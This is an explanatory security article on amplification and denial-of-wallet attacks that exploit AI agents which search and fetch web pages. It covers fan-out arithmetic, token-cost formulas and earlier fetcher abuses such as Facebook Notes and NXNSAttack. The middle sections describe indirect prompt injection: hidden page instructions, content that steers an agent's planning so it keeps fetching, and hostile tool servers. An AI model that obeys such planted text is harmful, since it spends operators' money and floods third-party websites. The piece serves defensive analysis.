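# Amplification attacks on AI tools that fetch web pages: how one request becomes many, and how to limit it

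## How does one question to an AI system become many web requests?

In an amplification attack, a small effort by the attacker makes other people's machines do much more work. AI systems that search and read the web are vulnerable to such attacks because one question, typed in a few seconds, can trigger dozens or hundreds of page requests. These requests go to websites whose owners know nothing of the question, and somebody has to pay for the computing behind them. An attacker can start this work or prolong it once it has begun. Neither requires a software bug, because making many requests for one question is part of how these products work.

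### The loop

A plain chatbot answers from what its language model learned in training. To let the model read current web pages, developers wrap it in a program that acts on its behalf. The result is an agent, a language model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, sees the results and decides whether to continue. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. The program sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns either an answer for the user or a structured request to use a tool, called a tool call. The program, not the model, carries out the request (or declines to), adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. Each round is called a turn, and the turns continue until the model returns an answer instead of another tool call.

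Suppose a user asks which of three heat pumps would be cheapest to run in a cold climate. The model has no current figures, so it requests three searches, one per product. The application sends the queries to a search engine and adds the results, with their titles and addresses, to the context (the text the model works from). The model picks two promising results for each product and makes six calls to the fetch tool, which retrieves the content of a web address as text. One manufacturer's page gives efficiency only for mild weather but links to a data sheet, so the model fetches that too. It then searches for local electricity prices, opens one page about them, and writes its answer. In total, the application has carried out four searches and eight fetches to answer one message.

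That run was modest, and the model chose each step. Vendors advertise this as a feature. OpenAI gives its models separate actions for searching, opening a page and finding text within a page. It recommends its reasoning models for questions that need several sources because they can refine their searches as they read. An earlier version of OpenAI's documentation described the model as deciding "whether to keep searching". Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* also lets the agent decide how much searching and reading a prompt requires.

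### Where the work multiplies

The number of searches depends on the question. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the company's Claude models typically use one to three searches to look up a single fact and can use ten or more for comparative research. A search by itself puts little load on the websites in the results, since the search provider answers from its own index, but the websites receive requests when the AI system fetches their pages.

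Fetches can also run in parallel, because a model may issue several tool calls in one turn. The number of calls or helpers that one step starts in parallel is called the fan-out. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, Anthropic's 2025 account of Claude's Research feature, describes a lead agent that splits the question into parts and starts three to five sub-agents at once. Each sub-agent runs its own loop and uses three or more tools in parallel. Even if each uses only three, nine to fifteen calls can run at the same time. The lead agent then reads the results and may start another batch.

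Anthropic also wrote effort guidelines into the prompts: one agent with three to ten calls for simple fact-finding, two to four sub-agents with ten to fifteen calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten sub-agents for complex research. The heat pump question would fall in the middle band, at 20 to 60 calls. Anthropic added the guidelines because early versions, without any attacker, started 50 sub-agents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and carried on when they already had sufficient results.

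Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* explains that Claude may open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, including those in earlier search or fetch results. Each page it reads can therefore supply more pages to read, and each link it follows adds one to the recursion depth (the number of links or delegations between an action and the original request). When the tool came out, the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, valued this rule as protection against data theft, in which an attacker usually gets the model to build an address containing the stolen data. The rule offers much less protection against amplification, because attackers can list the addresses they want opened on their own page. A developer can cap the number of fetches, but as of June 2026 Anthropic set no default limit.

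Redirects and failures can add some requests that neither the user nor the model intended. When a page has moved to a different host, Claude's WebFetch tool reports the new address to the model, which then makes a second call, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. Anthropic combines automatic retries with telling the agent that a tool is failing so that it can adapt, which can easily mean trying another source. OpenAI turns off automatic retries in its sample code for long research runs, presumably because a retry after a timeout could start the entire run again.

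The number of requests also depends on the type of fetcher. Anthropic's fetch tool retrieves a document and extracts the text, and does not handle pages that JavaScript assembles dynamically. An agent that drives a real browser also loads the page's images, style sheets, fonts and scripts, and the scripts can send requests of their own. One "open this page" action may then send the site dozens of requests instead of one.

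Caching can reduce the number of requests. Anthropic's fetch tool reuses stored results, and the WebFetch tool keeps a page for 15 minutes, so repeated requests for the same address may not reach the website again. Caching helps little when every address is different. The other factors can compound and make the number of requests grow steeply, since each sub-agent may run its own searches and each search may lead to several pages with links of their own.

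### Hundreds of pages in normal use

Deep research products, which take one prompt and return a long report with citations, are at the top of this range. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI promised a report drawn from hundreds of online sources within tens of minutes. Google estimates that a typical task takes about 80 search queries with its standard agent and up to about 160 with the Max version. Most tasks should finish within 20 minutes, and the maximum is 60. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more sources than it cites, so the finished report shows only part of this activity.

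This makes attacks hard to identify by request volume alone. A burst of 200 page requests from an AI company's servers may come from an attack or from a student asking about the semiconductor industry.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, divide the work of these products into four stages:

1. Retrieval: the agent queries a search engine and fetches selected pages, sometimes tens to hundreds of times in one session.
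2. Planning: it breaks the question into sub-questions, writes queries and decides, from what it has read, whether to follow up, change direction, dig into a source or stop.
3. Evidence integration: it filters the material, weighs credibility and resolves conflicts.
4. Report generation: it writes the text and attaches the citations.

An agent's planning determines how much traffic it produces during retrieval. The agent then uses what it retrieves in the next round of planning.

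### Instructions hidden in pages

A language model receives both its user's request and the text of a web page as words in its context, and nothing about this reliably stops it from treating words on the page as instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker doesn't need access to the conversation. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), it is enough to place text somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, an email, a document or a database record.

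A web page that contains instructions for an AI model may look normal to human visitors. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) built a fake council page about bin collections and hid six instructions in it, including one to run a command and one to start another agent. Four of the six reached the model as ordinary page text, because the tool that extracted the text ignored the styling that hid them on screen, such as white letters on a white background. The other two, in an HTML comment and an image description, did not reach the model.

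Such text is already on the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found about 15,300 confirmed instances in a scan of 1.2 billion addresses. A small set of reusable templates accounted for 95% of them. That is roughly one instance per 78,000 addresses, so an agent reading 300 random pages would rarely meet one, though agents do not choose pages at random. Some of these instructions may come from site owners trying to keep agents out rather than from criminals. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test set for injection detectors, includes 32,187 attacked pages with real injections that its makers observed on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026.

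Most discussion of prompt injection concerns stolen data or unwanted actions. Costa and colleagues note that an attacker might also want to raise the agent's operating cost, for example by making it take more turns or use expensive tools unnecessarily.

### Why the decision to stop is exposed

The model decides whether the research is finished based largely on the untrusted pages it has read. A page can include claims that the real figures are in an appendix, that the appendix has twelve parts, or that an earlier version contradicts them. Each claim is a reason to continue, since a careful researcher would check it. Luo and colleagues note that when a deep research agent is induced to do extra work, this is harder to notice than in other agents because the work looks reasonable.

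A page can also steer an agent without containing an instruction. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the attacker introduced a made-up criterion for comparing products. Across 3,520 research runs in a sandbox, this criterion put the attacker's product on top in 16% to 28% of reports, while conventional prompt injection had almost no effect under the same budget. The experiment measured recommendations, not numbers of requests, so it does not show that a page can keep an agent fetching. It does show that ordinary-looking content can steer the planning stage where hidden commands fail, and a defense that only looks for commands would miss such content.

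Fixing an agent's plan before it reads anything works for some tasks. Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks that a single predetermined sequence of tool calls can solve, whatever the data turn out to be, from tasks where the right next call depends on earlier results. Research is almost always the second kind, so the agent has to be free to react to what it reads. For example, the model found the link to the heat pump data sheet only after opening another page.

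The application can still refuse any tool call the model requests. A budget, meaning a limit on calls, time, tokens or money, therefore belongs in software outside the model. A hostile page may lead the model to request another hundred sources, but the software will refuse further calls once the limit is reached.

### Three attackers, two victims

The attackers differ in what they control.

- One attacker sends requests. All this takes is an account or a public chat window. The attacker can choose a question that demands a great deal of reading, or name the pages to open, and can repeat it. Luo and colleagues label this capability C4.
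- Another controls a page, either their own (C1) or one that accepts contributions, such as a forum thread or an encyclopedia entry (C2). This attacker sends nothing and waits for an agent working for an innocent user. The wait may be short: in one attack that Luo and colleagues review, a change of about 13 words to a frequently retrieved page ended up in front of the agent in 57% to 76% of simulated research runs.
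- A third controls a tool server. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this purpose, and whoever runs such a server writes the replies that the agent reads. The replies can report errors, promise further results or point to more addresses, and they can change from one call to the next. Luo and colleagues rank this as a stronger capability (C6) and found that none of their 34 core studies addressed it.

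One of the two parties harmed is the website that the agent fetches. Its owner sees traffic from the AI company rather than the attacker, which network engineers call reflection. Willison, for instance, saw requests from Claude's consumer app reach a test server under the name "Claude-User". The owner can block requests with that name, but doing so also blocks everyone else who uses the product.

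The other victim is whoever pays for the work, usually the business that runs the agent and buys model time and searches by the unit. When the harm is the bill, the attack is called a denial of wallet. The attacker can do this without involving anyone else's website, by using a maze of worthless pages on their own server.

A single attack can hurt both the AI tool's operator and the website, but a measure that protects one may not help the other. If the fetch tool shortens a long page before the model reads it, the operator saves money, but the website has already served the page. A cache spares the website a repeat visit, but the operator still pays for the model to read the stored copy.

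## How is the multiplication measured, and how fast can it grow?

Websites and operators lose different things in an amplification attack, so no single number describes the damage to both. The usual measures are ratios, borrowed from network security. In older attacks, a small forged query makes a public server send a much larger reply to the victim. CISA's *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, divides the bytes in the reply by the bytes in the query. The ratio is 28 to 54 for the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses, and 10,000 to 51,000 for Memcached, a program that websites use to cache data.

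For AI agents, researchers count requests, steps or tokens (the fragments of text that models process and providers bill for).

| Measure | Calculation | Whose harm it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Request amplification factor | Outbound requests caused, divided by requests the attacker had to send | The website's |
| Step or call amplification | Steps or tool calls under attack, divided by those in a normal run of the same task | Nobody's directly; it shows the agent's extra work |
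| Token or cost amplification | Tokens or money used under attack, divided by a baseline that varies between studies | The operator's |

### What each measure counts

The heat pump question caused 12 outbound requests, but only the eight page fetches reached the websites. If those eight were spread over six sites, most of the sites received only one request. A request factor is therefore of little use to a site owner unless it includes only the requests to that site.

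The denominator, the attacker's effort, is also hard to define. An attacker who plants a page and waits sends no requests, so the factor is undefined. *NXNSAttack* (2020), a paper on DNS, offers a partial solution by counting the attacker's replies as well as its queries. In this attack, the attacker sends one query to a resolver, a server that looks up names for others. The attacker's own name server replies with up to 135 invented server names, and the resolver tries to look up every one. By the paper's calculation, the resolver has to process 3,240 packets. Counting both the query and the name server's reply as the attacker's effort gives a factor of 1,620, while counting only the query would give 3,240. Measured in bytes, the factor is 163.

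For a planted web page, the equivalent measure would count each time the attacker's server delivers the page. If the text is on someone else's forum, the attacker's server has no deliveries to count, so the number of requests per agent run is more useful than any ratio.

Counting bytes matters when the files are large, but the resulting ratio depends heavily on the victim. *CDN Tsunami* (2026) discusses earlier attacks through content delivery networks, which serve copies of websites from many locations. One reached a factor of 43,000, but only against sites that host large files and allow partial downloads. Another exceeded 100,000 against sites with very large images and automatic image optimization.

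Step amplification is the number of steps an attacked agent takes before stopping, divided by the number it would normally take. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 3.57. Its experiments used simulated tools, so no website received a request and the ratio doesn't measure traffic. Even with real tools, one step might contain ten parallel fetches or none. Counting tool calls comes closer to measuring traffic, though some calls only read a calendar or update a record.

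*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures the multiplication for the operator by dividing the total input tokens across all model calls in a session by the input tokens of the first call. It reports dollar costs separately because two sessions with the same ratio can have very different bills.

### Why ratios from different studies cannot be ranked

The measured ratio depends on the choice of baseline, even within one study. In *OverServe*, Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an extra tool that checks whether a background process has finished, and a prompt asking it to confirm this before stopping. The agent kept checking while the process received updates, and it made 40 calls on a task that normally took 4, a ratio of 10. With the same tool and prompt but no updates pending, the agent made 5 calls, which gives a ratio of 8.

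The 40 calls also reflect a limit of 40 turns. With a limit of 200, an attack on the same task reached 200 calls, 40 times a baseline of 5. These runs don't show where the agent would have stopped by itself, so the higher ratio mostly reflects the higher limit.

A ratio alone also doesn't show how much work the attack added. On one of Yu and colleagues' tasks, calls rose from 2 to 16 (8 times as many), and on another they rose from 30 to 44 (1.47 times as many). Both attacks added 14 calls, so if each call had fetched a page, the websites would have seen the same extra traffic.

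The gaps between measures are wider for tokens. *ReasoningBomb* (2026), an attack that makes models reason at great length, has a reported ratio of 286.7. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that this ratio divides the length of the model's output by the length of the attacker's prompt. The attack used 6 to 7 times as many tokens as ordinary queries.

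*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) reports costs per query up to 658 times normal and more than 60,000 tokens generated. If both figures come from the same run, the normal run produced only about 90 tokens. Generating 60,000 tokens costs $2.40 at $40 per million output tokens, the price Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives for Claude Fable 5.2. Zhang and colleagues' highest token ratio was 14,293, but the most expensive attack session they could price cost $3.40. When they compared a simple version of the attack with a harmless run, both fixed at four turns, the attack cost only 25% to 31% more.

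Even a small total can matter if the attacker can repeat the attack with little effort. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the attacker's effort alongside the ratio and counting failed attempts. For example, a message that triggers 500 extra requests but works once in 50 tries averages 10 extra requests per message sent. For the baseline, they recommend the median of normal runs that match the attacked one in model, settings and type of task.

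Surý (2024), in *DNSbomb attack*, wrote that developers of BIND, a widely used DNS server, ignore cases where one incoming message causes around 100 outgoing ones, but worry about 1,000 or unlimited growth. This rough threshold would work badly for agents, since a deep research product may read hundreds of pages for an innocent user. Serving a page can also take far more work than answering a DNS lookup.

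### How fast a crawl can grow

Suppose an agent opens one page, follows b links from it, follows b links from each of those pages, and continues to depth d. The total number of pages is

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1), for b greater than 1.

If the agent follows b = 10 links per page to depth d = 3, it fetches 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 pages, nine in ten of them at the deepest level. The total is 111 pages at depth 2 and 11,111 at depth 4. Following five links per page to depth 3 reduces the total to 156.

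These numbers are upper limits because they assume that every link leads to a new address, that no request is served from a cache, and that the agent follows every link it is supposed to. On real sites, many links lead back to pages the agent has already seen. An attacker who generates pages automatically can supply endless new addresses, but these add requests only if the agent follows them and the software permits it.

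*NXNSAttack* includes a test of such a tree with two levels. One query caused 74 lookups, and the reply to each caused up to 270 more, for up to 19,980 lookups at the second level. The authors calculated that the victim would process 239,760 packets but measured 81,428, about a third, because the resolver could not handle so many lookups at once and lost many of them. A large enough crawl would probably reach similar limits in the agent's own software.

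One page can also take more than one request. Each redirect adds one, and each retry may repeat the whole chain. If every address redirects once and the page loads only on the third attempt, the fetch tool sends six requests per page. Similarly, when a DNS reply is too large for the usual protocol, the resolver repeats the lookup over a slower one, and the exchange grows from 2 packets to 12.

A real browser adds many more requests. HTTP Archive's *Page Weight*, part of a long-running survey of how websites are built, found that in July 2025 the median page made 77 requests on desktop and 72 on mobile. The median was 71 for inner pages, which make up most of a crawl. The table applies these multipliers to the crawl of 1,111 pages.

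| How the agent loads each page | Requests per page | Total requests |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1 | 1,111 |
| Text only, after one redirect | 2 | 2,222 |
| Text only, one redirect, success on the third attempt | 6 | 6,666 |
| Real browser, median inner page | 71 | 78,881 |

The website would receive fewer than 78,881 requests. Some would go to other companies' servers for advertisements, analytics or social media widgets, and a browser can reuse style sheets and scripts that several pages share.

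### How fast the token bill can grow

The operator's costs grow when the runtime (the program around the model) resends the whole conversation each turn, because the operator then pays for the first fetched page again with every later call to the model.

Let P be the number of tokens in the first call (the instructions, tool descriptions and question), T the number that each tool result adds, and N the number of model calls. The first call contains P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the last P + (N − 1)T. Zhang and colleagues give the sum as

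N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T.

With P = 2,000, T = 5,000 and N = 20, this is 40,000 + 950,000 = 990,000 tokens, or 495 times the first call. The agent has read only 95,000 tokens of new text, from 19 results. If the runtime had shown each result to the model once and then dropped it, the total would have been 135,000 tokens.

Nothing in this example is hostile, and an ordinary research run of the same length would also score 495 on Zhang and colleagues' measure, so a high score alone is not evidence of an attack. Prolonging a run increases the total more than lengthening its results does. Doubling the length of every result to 10,000 tokens slightly less than doubles the total, to 1.94 million, while doubling the number of calls to 40 roughly quadruples it, to 3.98 million. The formula leaves out the model's own output, which the runtime may also resend and which costs more per token.

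Prompt caching makes the repetition cheaper without reducing the number of tokens. The provider stores the processed beginning of the prompt and charges less when the next call starts with the same text. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million ordinary input tokens, $10 per million tokens written to a five-minute cache, and $0.20 per million tokens read from it.

Without caching, the 990,000 tokens cost $7.92. If caching works perfectly, the runtime writes each of the 97,000 distinct tokens to the cache once, for $0.97, and reads the other 893,000 from it, for $0.18. The total is $1.15, a saving of about 85%. On models with Anthropic's standard discount, where reading from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price, the saving would be about 79%.

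Caching also slows the growth in cost. Going from 20 to 40 calls quadruples the cost of an uncached run but multiplies the cost of a cached run by only 2.4, to about $2.73. The cost of repeated reading still grows with the square of the number of calls, but at these prices it stays below the cost of writing until a run reaches about 100 calls.

The saving disappears if the cache expires between calls. A hostile tool server could wait more than five minutes before each reply, forcing the runtime to write the entire conversation to the cache again each time. The 20 calls would then cost $9.90, more than without caching. A one-hour cache would outlast such delays. Writing to it costs $16 per million tokens, which would bring the bill to about $1.73.

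### Total volume and peak rate

A thousand fetches spread evenly over an hour amount to one every 3.6 seconds, which almost any website can handle. If the same thousand arrive within one second, a small site that runs a database query for each page may stop responding. The request amplification factor is the same in both cases. A limit of 1,000 requests per hour would allow the one-second burst too, unless a second limit covered shorter periods.

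An attack on DNS called DNSBomb shows how much timing can matter. The attacker slowly sends queries to a resolver, forging the victim's address as the sender, while the attacker's own name server withholds the answer. When that server responds, the resolver sends all the waiting replies to the victim at once. According to *Rate Limits in BIND 9 Effective vs. DNSBomb Vulnerability*, published by ISC, which maintains BIND, up to 1,000 queries sent over 10 seconds can produce a single burst of replies. Each query still gets only one reply, so ISC puts the packet amplification at 1, meaning none. Li, in *New DNS-based Pulsing DoS Attack (DNSBomb) of BIND*, reported a bandwidth factor above 20,000 for the same attack, with a peak near 8.7 gigabits per second.

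ISC concluded that the attack was no significant threat to BIND, because the server by default keeps at most 1,000 requests waiting. New requests push out the oldest, so an attacker who sends 100,000 queries produces a much higher total but no larger burst than one who sends 1,000.

For an agent, the peak depends mainly on how many fetches run at once and how long each takes. Anthropic's multi-agent example allowed for nine to fifteen simultaneous tool calls. If fifteen text-only fetches go to the same website and each takes a second, the site receives about 15 requests per second. At that pace, the crawl of 1,111 pages would take more than a minute, plus the time the model needs to read and choose links. Fifteen browsers opening median inner pages would make 1,065 requests within a few seconds, though not all to the same site.

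Running fetches in parallel lowers the operator's bill. With the same P and T as before, an agent that reads 20 pages one at a time makes 21 model calls and processes 1,092,000 input tokens. If it fetches them in four batches of five, it makes five model calls and processes 260,000 input tokens, less than a quarter as many. The website serves 20 pages either way, but with batching the requests arrive five at a time. An operator trying to save tokens therefore has a reason to use larger batches, which makes the bursts worse for the website.

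## How have services that fetch pages on command been turned against websites?

Web services fetched pages for strangers long before AI agents existed. A spreadsheet loads a picture from an address in one of its cells, a social network builds a preview of a link, and a DNS resolver looks up names for anyone who asks. As with agents, the person giving the command sends very little data, and the website receives requests only from the service. Such services have flooded websites with requests since at least 2012, sometimes because of an attacker and sometimes by accident. In January 2025, a security researcher reported a flaw in ChatGPT that worked in much the same way.

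### Downloading the same files over and over

In April 2012 Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University, noticed that his Amazon bill was growing. He had put thumbnails of pictures into a Google spreadsheet and invited people to describe them. Google's servers kept downloading the originals from his storage account at Amazon, which charges for outgoing data. McMillan (2012) reported in *Oops! Amazon Web Services Customer Unleashes ‘Denial of Money’ Attack* that the bill was $1,177.76 and rising by $50 to $100 every hour.

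Security Affairs' *Google used as cyber weapon. New attack method found* describes his investigation. An email from Amazon alerted him to charges of $720, about seven times the usual amount. Softpedia's *Expert Accidentally Finds How DOS Attacks Can Be Launched Via Google* recounts that he first suspected a script that backed up his photos, but Amazon did not charge for incoming data. He then turned on logging and saw 250 gigabytes leaving his account every hour. The requests came from Feedfetcher, a Google program that retrieved addresses users had added to Google's services.

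Google treated the addresses in the spreadsheet as private, so it kept no copies of the pictures and downloaded them again every hour. Feedfetcher also ignored robots.txt, the file in which site owners tell crawlers what not to fetch. The pictures were on a host that Amazon shared among many customers. Google had no reason to limit its connections to such a huge host, although a single customer was paying for this traffic.

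Some of the published figures conflict. McMillan wrote that Google had taken nearly nine terabits, while Security Affairs reported 8.8 terabytes, eight times as much, at a cost of $1,065. The second figure must be right, because it works out at 12 cents per gigabyte, Amazon's price at the time. For nine terabits, the same bill would have been nearly a dollar per gigabyte. McMillan also counted 25,000 pictures. Ipeirotis put the maximum size of a picture at one megabyte, so 250 gigabytes an hour meant at least 250,000 downloads, or about 70 a second. If McMillan's count is correct, Google was fetching each picture around ten times an hour.

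Ipeirotis called this a "Denial of Money" attack, a form of denial of wallet in which the website's owner gets the bill instead of the business running the fetcher. The bill could grow so large because Amazon's servers handled the load easily. Ipeirotis could stop the traffic by removing the addresses from his own spreadsheet, but someone whose files were listed in an attacker's spreadsheet would not have that option. Security Affairs reported no fix by Google.

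Keeping copies would have saved him most of the cost. Facebook did keep copies, but in 2014 the researcher Chaman Thapa found a way around them. Facebook Notes, a blogging feature, let users include pictures from any website, and Facebook's servers downloaded each picture once and stored it. HackingHOst's *Using Facebook Notes to DDoS any website* (2014), a repost of Thapa's own account, explains that Facebook recognized a stored picture by its full address, so adding a random parameter to the address made Facebook treat an old file as new. Most web servers ignore parameters they don't recognize and send the same file again.

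*DDoS Websites Using Facebook Servers* (The Hacker News, 2014) reported that a Facebook note could contain more than 1,000 links and that a user could create about 100 notes. Opening one note therefore caused about 1,000 downloads, a request amplification factor of 1,000, and the notes from a single account could cause about 100,000. SiliconANGLE (2014) reported that thousands of requests reached Thapa's test server within a couple of seconds.

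Thapa then replaced the pictures with a 13-megabyte file. According to SiliconANGLE, his server sent out 900 megabits per second and recorded 180,000 hits. That rate equals fewer than nine complete copies of the file per second. A request limit would have to be very strict to stop nine requests per second, so a fetcher that retrieves large files also needs a limit on bytes.

Thapa had reported the flaw on March 3, 2014, and Facebook declined to fix it. According to Softpedia, the company replied that it could not protect small sites "without also significantly degrading the overall functionality". In June another researcher, Cojocariu, reported a similar flaw. Facebook fixed that one by July 28 and paid him $500. Part of the problem seemed to remain, but the fix suggests that at least a partial remedy was possible.

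Thapa found a similar weakness at Google, and Seebacher wrote in *How Hackers Can Use Facebook, Google to Crash Your Website* that neither Facebook nor Google seemed overly concerned. Luka Sikic later bypassed the cache of another Google service and generated more than 700 megabits per second of traffic with 10,000 requests, according to Security Affairs' *Out-of-band resource load in Google allows attacker to launch a DDoS attack*.

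### Thousands of servers that each send a little

In March 2014 attackers used other people's WordPress blogs to request a victim's page. WordPress, the most popular blogging software, has a feature called pingback. When one blog links to another, it notifies the second blog, which opens the linking page to check that the link is there. An attacker can send a false notification that names the victim's page as the linking page, and the blog then requests that page. Pingback is on by default, according to SecurityWeek's *More Than 162,000 WordPress Websites Leveraged to Launch DDoS*.

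One popular site went down under hundreds of requests per second, each forcing its server to load the page in full. Its hosting company then took it offline. Help Net Security's *Over 162,000 WordPress sites exploited in DDoS attack* reports that the security firm Sucuri traced the requests to 162,000 legitimate WordPress sites. According to Silicon UK, Sucuri counted these within a few hours and then stopped, partly to keep its logs readable. In the same week, attackers used more than 42,000 blogs to attack KrebsOnSecurity (2014), a security news site.

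The request amplification factor of this attack was only 1, since each false notification caused one request. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute doubted that it amplified traffic much, but pointed out that it hid the attacker. The victim saw requests coming from ordinary blogs. The victim's server also had to do far more work to build each page than the attacker did to send a notification.

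The blogs' owners had little chance of noticing. If 162,000 blogs together send 500 requests per second, each blog sends one about every five minutes, which is too infrequent for any reasonable rate limit on a single blog to stop.

The remedy was for the owners of the sites sending the requests to turn off pingbacks. Help Net Security called this easy, but Ullrich said it was not quite easy, because owners had to add a few lines of code, and deleting the whole file that handled pingbacks would break other features. It also depended on thousands of owners who were not suffering from the attack. The victim could only filter the requests as they arrived.

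Mastodon, a social network made up of thousands of independent servers, produces similar traffic without any attacker. When someone posts a link, every server that receives the post visits the linked page to build its own preview, because servers don't share previews. This typically takes one or two requests per server. Partridge stresses in *Request amplification in Mastodon* that the developers intended this behavior. Users have complained about it since 2017, when one filed a report titled "Mastodon can be used as a DDoS tool".

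Partridge tested it in 2022 with a post of about 3 kilobytes. Servers requested 114.7 megabytes from his site in just under five minutes, which It's FOSS, a website about open-source software, cites as an amplification of 36,704 to 1. This is a ratio of bytes, not of requests. It also overstates the load on his site, which averaged only about 3 megabits per second. Thapa's test reached 300 times that rate, even though its ratio, counted in requests, was much smaller.

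However, an average over five minutes can hide a short peak. It's FOSS found that its site became slow or unresponsive every time it shared a link. Slashdot's *Is Mastodon's Link-Previewing Overloading Servers* mentions a reader who doubted that short descriptions and thumbnails could do this and suspected that the websites were poorly optimized. Both may be right, since a site that serves stored pages can handle a much larger burst of requests.

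The obvious solution is for the first server to build the preview and send it with the post, but a dishonest server could then attach a false headline to a real newspaper's link. *FEP-8967*, a proposal for the protocol that Mastodon uses, would let publishers supply a preview and let servers that trust them skip the fetch. *Link previews should not be generated by each instance* also considers previews signed by the linked website. This would solve the trust problem, but websites everywhere would have to take part, which could take years. A fix was once on the list for Mastodon 4.3.0, though It's FOSS doubted that it was still coming. Meanwhile, Mastodon servers stagger their fetches, which lowers the peak in traffic but not the total number of requests.

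### A lookup limit with an exemption

The attack described in *NXNSAttack* works because a DNS resolver looks up the address of every name server listed in a reply, even if the names are invented. Resolvers do this because a domain usually has several name servers in case one fails, and a resolver that already knows all their addresses can switch quickly or choose the fastest.

BIND already stopped after 75 queries for any one client request, but it did not count queries to the root servers or to the servers for top-level domains such as .com. The limit held an attack on an ordinary domain's name server to 74 lookups, but the resolver made 270 if the invented names ended in .com. Each of these also took six times as many packets, because the long replies from the .com servers made the resolver repeat the query over a slower protocol. Together, these effects raised the amplification factor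 from 74 to 1,620.

Even without the exemption, a limit of 75 was too high. The researchers' first report, preserved in ISC's *[CVE-2020-8616] BIND does not sufficiently limit the number of fetches*, described a reply with 20 invented names that caused more than 90 packets, an amplification factor of 45. They later sent single requests to public resolvers run by companies such as Google and Cloudflare and measured factors between 30 and 569.

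Their remedy, MaxFetch(1), makes the resolver look up one additional name server per client request instead of all of them at once. Repeated requests for a popular domain soon lead the resolver to look up the rest, while each malicious query causes little work. In a simulation with 10,000 malicious queries, the modified BIND exchanged 60,061 packets instead of 1,500,319, and the amplification factor fell from 75 to 3.

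The researchers also tested whether the change would harm ordinary users. When both versions looked up 100,000 popular domains, the modified one used 13% fewer packets, and its average response time was 156 milliseconds, compared with 157 for the original. On a day of real queries from a university campus, the original version failed 18,911 times and the modified one 18,910 times, so most of the extra lookups were evidently unnecessary.

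ISC disclosed the flaw on May 19, 2020. ISC's *CVE-2020-8616* (2020) says that the extra work can slow the resolver and that an attacker can use the resolver as a reflector against someone else. ISC knew of no real attacks at that point. According to ISC's *Release Notes for BIND Version 9.16.3*, the corrected software makes at most four lookups per domain for missing name server addresses, and it counts queries to root and top-level servers toward the overall limit. Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and several other providers also patched their systems, most with some form of MaxFetch.

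In an article also titled *NXNSAttack*, Petr Špaček of the Czech domain registry CZ.NIC wrote that such limits only mitigate the attack, because it uses a basic principle of DNS. The protocol does not specify how many lookups are enough, so each vendor had to make up its own limit. He cited an estimate that .com and other top-level domains hold faulty entries for 4% of the domains directly under them. A resolver may need extra attempts to reach those domains, and too low a limit could make them unreachable.

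In a comment on Špaček's article, Geoff Huston pointed out that the advice to limit the work done for one query dates back to a 1987 DNS specification, and that vendors had released patches for a related attack in 2014. Špaček replied that those patches had not stopped the new attack, so developers who know the general rule can still miss a way around it.

They were still finding such routes in 2026. A domain could list ten name servers that all pointed to the same set of addresses, and BIND would waste time querying the duplicates. According to ISC's *Release Notes* for version 9.18.49, BIND now contacts each address once per attempt and stores no more than six for each name server. The ChatGPT service that Benjamin Flesch examined in January 2025 neither removed duplicates nor enforced a maximum.

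### The ChatGPT flaw of January 2025

When ChatGPT cited websites in an answer, it sent their addresses to a separate OpenAI service, which visited the pages to collect information. Flesch, a security researcher, found that an outsider could send this service a list of links directly. His advisory, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Report 4541* (2025), says the attack is simple to carry out and requires no special privileges or action by another user.

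The service did not limit the number of links in a list or check whether several led to the same page or website. It fetched them all immediately from OpenAI's servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Qrator Labs' *How ChatGPT accidentally became a DDoS weapon* calls the two missing checks basic safeguards that most secure web services would have. Qrator sells protection against such attacks, but its judgment seems fair, since limiting a list's length takes only a line or two of code.

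Flesch's demonstration used 50 links, so one request to OpenAI caused 50 requests to the target, a request amplification factor of 50. He wrote that the target's log would show many connection attempts in the same second. The advisory includes four lines from such a log, with requests from three server addresses. These lines give the date but not the time of day, so his description is the only evidence for the timing.

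The larger numbers came from the press. Thomas Claburn of The Register wrote that the flaw could turn one request into 20 to 5,000 or more requests to a website every second. Dataconomy's *Can ChatGPT be used for DDoS attacks* (2025) repeated the 5,000 figure. The advisory says only that one request could carry many thousands of links, and it includes no test with that many.

A factor of 5,000 is plausible if it counts requests per list. A list of 5,000 links of 50 characters each is about 250 kilobytes, and an attacker with an ordinary home connection could send one every second. It is less certain that OpenAI's servers would have sent all 5,000 requests within that second. In the largest NXNSAttack test, the resolver handled only about a third of the expected traffic, though OpenAI's crawler ran on many machines and might have done better.

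Flesch rated the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for security flaws. The rating was his own, but *CVE-2020-8616* (2020), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, gives the BIND flaw the same base score for the same combination of properties. Both flaws are easy to exploit over the network and harm the availability of a system other than the faulty one. ISC scored the BIND flaw at 8.0 because CVSS lowers the rating once an official fix exists.

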